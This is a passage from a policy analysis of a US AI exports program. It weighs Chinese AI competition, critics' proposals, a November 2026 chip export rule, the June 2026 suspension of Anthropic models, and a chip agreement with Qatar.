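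Congress could pass a short extension to keep EXIM open while debating a longer one. The bank could then approve loans that are nearly ready, but a hospital network just starting negotiations could not be sure that EXIM would still be able to lend when it needed an answer. DFC and USTDA operate under separate laws, so they could keep working if EXIM's charter lapsed. DFC might finance some of the data centers in the packages, but it would have to judge them as investments, and USTDA cannot replace a loan for tens of millions of dollars of servers.

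## Whether the program can reduce reliance on Chinese AI

Federal help can win a sale for an American company without making the buyer less dependent on China. The buyer may never have considered a Chinese supplier, or it may run a Chinese model on its new American servers. The program's effect on reliance on Chinese AI therefore depends on what Chinese companies can offer in each layer of the AI stack and on which buyers the program reaches.

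### What China can sell

China is weakest in hardware. Its leading designer of AI chips is Huawei. Somala and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, estimated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Huawei's best chip of the year has about one-seventh the performance of Nvidia's B300. Altogether, Huawei would produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030, largely because export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

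Chinese data centers reflect the shortage. Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), another Epoch AI study, uses satellite images of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. It estimates how much power the buildings could supply to computers from their cooling equipment, and which chips were inside from Huawei's sales. The resulting estimate is that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or 12% at the top of the range.

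China is closer to the United States in buildings and power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States.

Huawei has few chips to spare for foreign customers. On September 17, 2026, The Straits Times listed Malaysia and Egypt among the markets Huawei was exploring, in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. Four days later, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei had put its international plans on hold.

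Chinese models are much stronger competitors. Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier of AI model development and cite GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as the latest in a series of striking open-weight releases. Buyers can download such models for free and pay only for the computing power to run them. Hugging Face, which hosts many of these downloads, says in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that efficient open-weight models are gaining users. Nobody can count those users precisely, because a company can run a downloaded model on its own servers without telling the developer.

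Chinese open-weight models also outperform American ones in many languages, including some less widely spoken ones, according to CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025). CNAS also described "AI in a box" packages from Huawei and Alibaba, which combine Huawei's chips with Alibaba's cloud services and ready-made models. These are the closest Chinese equivalent to the American packages, although the chip shortage limits how many the companies can deliver.

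Customers can use free software to run open-weight Chinese models on Nvidia or AMD chips, so selling American hardware does not keep Chinese models out. If the Kenyan hospitals installed a Chinese model on American servers, the sale would displace Huawei chips that were probably not available anyway, and the hospitals would still be using a Chinese model.

The order treats using a Chinese model as dependence on adversaries' technology whether hospitals run it on their own servers or rent it through a Chinese cloud service, but the risks are quite different. A Chinese developer cannot switch off a copy that is already on the hospitals' servers, though they would still rely on the developer for new versions, and the model could contain political bias or hidden security flaws. A Chinese cloud provider could also cut the hospitals off or might be able to see patients' data.

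### Sales that would have happened anyway

Winter-Levy and Tawil published their criticism while the call for proposals was still open. They support the program's goal and think American AI can compete on its merits in most contested markets. But they object that Commerce left companies to choose the markets, so the program could be credited with sales to friendly countries that needed no help. The first project marketed under the program was a data center in South Korea, a close ally where American suppliers were already well established.

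They also argued that the program gives foreign governments too little say. Many governments want American technology but do not want to look dependent on Washington, and a package with a federal label makes that impression harder to avoid. Commerce named no priority countries and used fewer than 70 words to explain its four criteria for judging the national interest.

Winter-Levy and Tawil proposed several changes:

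- Commerce should publish a list of priority markets, concentrating on large countries that might otherwise become locked into Chinese technology.
- Companies should identify the specific obstacle blocking a sale and explain how federal help would remove it.
- Officials should look for serious buyers and for uses that would be costly to switch later.
- Where the government initiates a deal, Commerce and USTDA should turn the foreign buyer's needs into a written request, let American companies compete, and leave the choice to the buyer.

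They would also put more effort into on-demand consortia unless Commerce gives the pre-set ones a clearer strategy. A company with a particular customer can say what is holding up the sale, but a pre-set consortium may not have a customer.

CNAS had made a similar argument about public money in December 2025. It recommended welcoming all foreign markets but reserving scarce resources for "swing markets", where private companies may invest less than American strategic interests would justify.

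That rule is difficult to apply, because a project may lack private money for good reason. Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledged that the deals that most need federal support are also the most likely to cost more than they are worth. Governments in contested markets are also the most inclined to buy from both the United States and China.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, was more favorable in its 2025 comments, *American AI Exports Program*. It called the program a strong opportunity to cement the American lead over China and wanted it to serve close allies first, including Israel, Japan and South Korea. FDD argued that allies are more likely to enforce compatible security rules and can contribute useful technology, such as battle-tested systems from Ukraine and Israel. By that standard, the South Korean data center was a sensible place to start.

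FDD's approach would probably make it harder for China to obtain American chips, but it would do less to win over countries that are seriously considering Chinese suppliers. FDD also wanted stricter ownership rules than Commerce, whose general ban applies only to majority ownership. It proposed requiring disclosure from, and possibly excluding, companies in which an adversary-controlled investor owns at least 10%, or 5% in sensitive sectors such as healthcare.

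The administration does not appear to have answered these critics directly. It argues more generally that government advocacy wins business. In October 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credited that advocacy with $383 billion in deals since January 20, 2025, more than five times the $73.4 billion in the same period under Biden. The total is not specific to AI, and it counts deals that companies won after receiving government help, some of which they might have won anyway.

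To decide the matter, Commerce would need to know what each buyer would have chosen without federal help. For the Kenyan hospitals, the possibilities include these:

| Choice without federal help | Effect if they buy the full American package |
|---|---|
| The same American package | Federal help changes nothing |
| American servers with a Chinese model | Reliance on China falls in the model layer |
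| A complete Chinese package | Reliance on China falls in every layer |
| No AI system yet | No immediate fall, but a later Chinese sale is less likely |

Commerce favors proposals in which federal involvement could change the buyer's decision, so consortia have an incentive to say that it would. A rival Chinese bid, a rejected application for private credit or a previous failed sale would be better evidence than their own claims.

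Commerce could also compare sales of the 33 designated packages with sales of the 45 it did not designate in the first round. If the designated packages sold more, federal help might be the reason, but Commerce may simply have picked the stronger proposals. Comparing similar proposals, some designated and some not, would be more informative, though the result would still be uncertain with so few packages.

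### The November chip rule

Commerce promotes American chips through the program, but it has also made them harder to sell in several contested markets. Since November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required a license to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It considers these countries more likely than most to be used to divert chips to forbidden users, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. The requirement does not apply to recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States, if the exporter meets reporting rules.

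A package for one of these countries may therefore depend on who will own the servers. An American cloud company could send chips to its own data center in São Paulo without this license, and the Brazilian hospital network from the financing example could rent computing power there instead of buying servers.

This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local operators, which may not appeal to a government that wants more control over its own AI. All five countries are in Southeast Asia or Latin America, regions that Winter-Levy and Tawil, who are critics of the program, named as markets where China is moving quickly. A long wait for a license could help Huawei win business in Malaysia, if it had enough chips to supply.

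Priority in license reviews has made designation more useful in these countries, but a buyer may not want to sign a contract before the bureau decides on the license.

The rule also covers data centers anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in US chip controls, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Separate data centers count together if their operator has linked them to work as one.

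A Nairobi data center that planned to rent that much capacity to a Chinese company would need a license for its American chips. One that already provides such services has until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to get a license or face future export restrictions. The license requirement does not cover commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. Operators will have to check who owns their customers, and some may lose Chinese tenants whose rent would have helped pay for the building.

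The security argument is that controls on shipping chips to China achieve little if Chinese companies can use the same chips over the internet. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials said they wanted to stop companies from evading the controls this way while still promoting American technology for legitimate uses. FDD had warned a year earlier that China was smuggling components through neighboring countries.

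Controls on China also help the program by limiting the competition. CNAS argued that they had slowed Chinese AI exports because China needed its limited chip production at home. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million H200s, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China could use that power to build data centers abroad that compete with American ones. Controls on third countries are harder to reconcile with the program because they can delay sales to the buyers it is meant to attract.

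Officials also need enough time to review all these transactions. CNAS warned in 2025 that US government capacity was already strained. The November rule is likely to bring more license applications, and Commerce has set no limit on the number of packages it will designate. If many packages qualify for priority, each may still have a long wait unless the Bureau of Industry and Security has enough staff.

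### The fear of being cut off

Foreign buyers also have to consider whether Washington could take away a model they have come to rely on. In June 2026 they saw how quickly this could happen with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models.

On June 12, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license for any export of its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter.

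Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to make sure it complied. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but disputed that this justified withdrawing the model. Its other models remained available.

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, the day the call for proposals closed, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Access began to return on July 1, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Companies had therefore been preparing packages to sell abroad while their government was blocking foreign access to two of the most advanced American models.

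Politicians in allied countries reacted strongly. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others could unplug infrastructure they control (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models and said, "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026).

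In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) argued that the administration had "set fire to its own strategy". Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led many Europeans to look for alternatives to American technology. He expected the Anthropic order to have a similar effect. He noted that 46 countries were already funding about 135 sovereign AI projects, which aim to give governments more control over the AI they use.

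Technological independence is hard to achieve. The European Union had published plans to strengthen its own technology industry on June 3, nine days before the order. But it still relies on foreign companies for more than 70% of its cloud computing, Nolan reported, and the proposal would require only about 10% of cloud contracts to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. Some governments have still taken steps toward independence. France, for example, moved its national health data from Microsoft to a domestic supplier after years of controversy over possible American access, according to Winter-Levy and Tawil.

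A buyer leaving an American supplier could download a Chinese open-weight model instead of choosing a local supplier. The model would keep working even if Washington or Beijing objected, so fear of an American cutoff could help Chinese developers. A consortium could respond by offering an American open-weight model that the customer runs on its own servers, although the customer might still need an export license for the chips.

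The administration has tried to reassure buyers. At a summit in India in February 2026, Kratsios offered to help partner countries achieve strategic autonomy, Kerry wrote. CNAS had recommended common technical standards that would let customers change suppliers. These might make an American package easier to accept, but would also make it easier to replace later with a Chinese one. Designation does not protect a buyer from another order like the one in June.

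### The Qatar agreement

On November 23, 2026, a week after announcing the first packages, Commerce agreed to authorize the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. The department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) valued the chips at tens of billions of dollars. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centers in Qatar.

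Commerce did not mention the exports program in its announcement. Unlike designation, the agreement also gives Qatar a commitment to authorize a specific number of chips, subject to requirements on physical security, remote access and customer checks. Commerce referred to earlier deals with similar requirements with other countries in the region. This suggests that governments making very large purchases can negotiate directly with Washington and have little need for the program.

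The two routes may still overlap. Companies in designated consortia could supply the chips or operate the data centers, and Commerce could later present those sales as results of the program. That would make it even harder to tell what designation had achieved.

It is also unclear whether the agreement reduces reliance on Chinese hardware. If all 300,000 chips performed like Nvidia's B300, they would provide about nine times the estimated computing power of Huawei's Horinger site. Huawei could hardly have made a comparable offer while it was short of chips at home. Without the agreement, Qatar would more likely have bought fewer American chips or bought them later. Chinese models are a more realistic competitor than Chinese hardware, and Commerce did not say whether QAI may run those models on the chips it buys.
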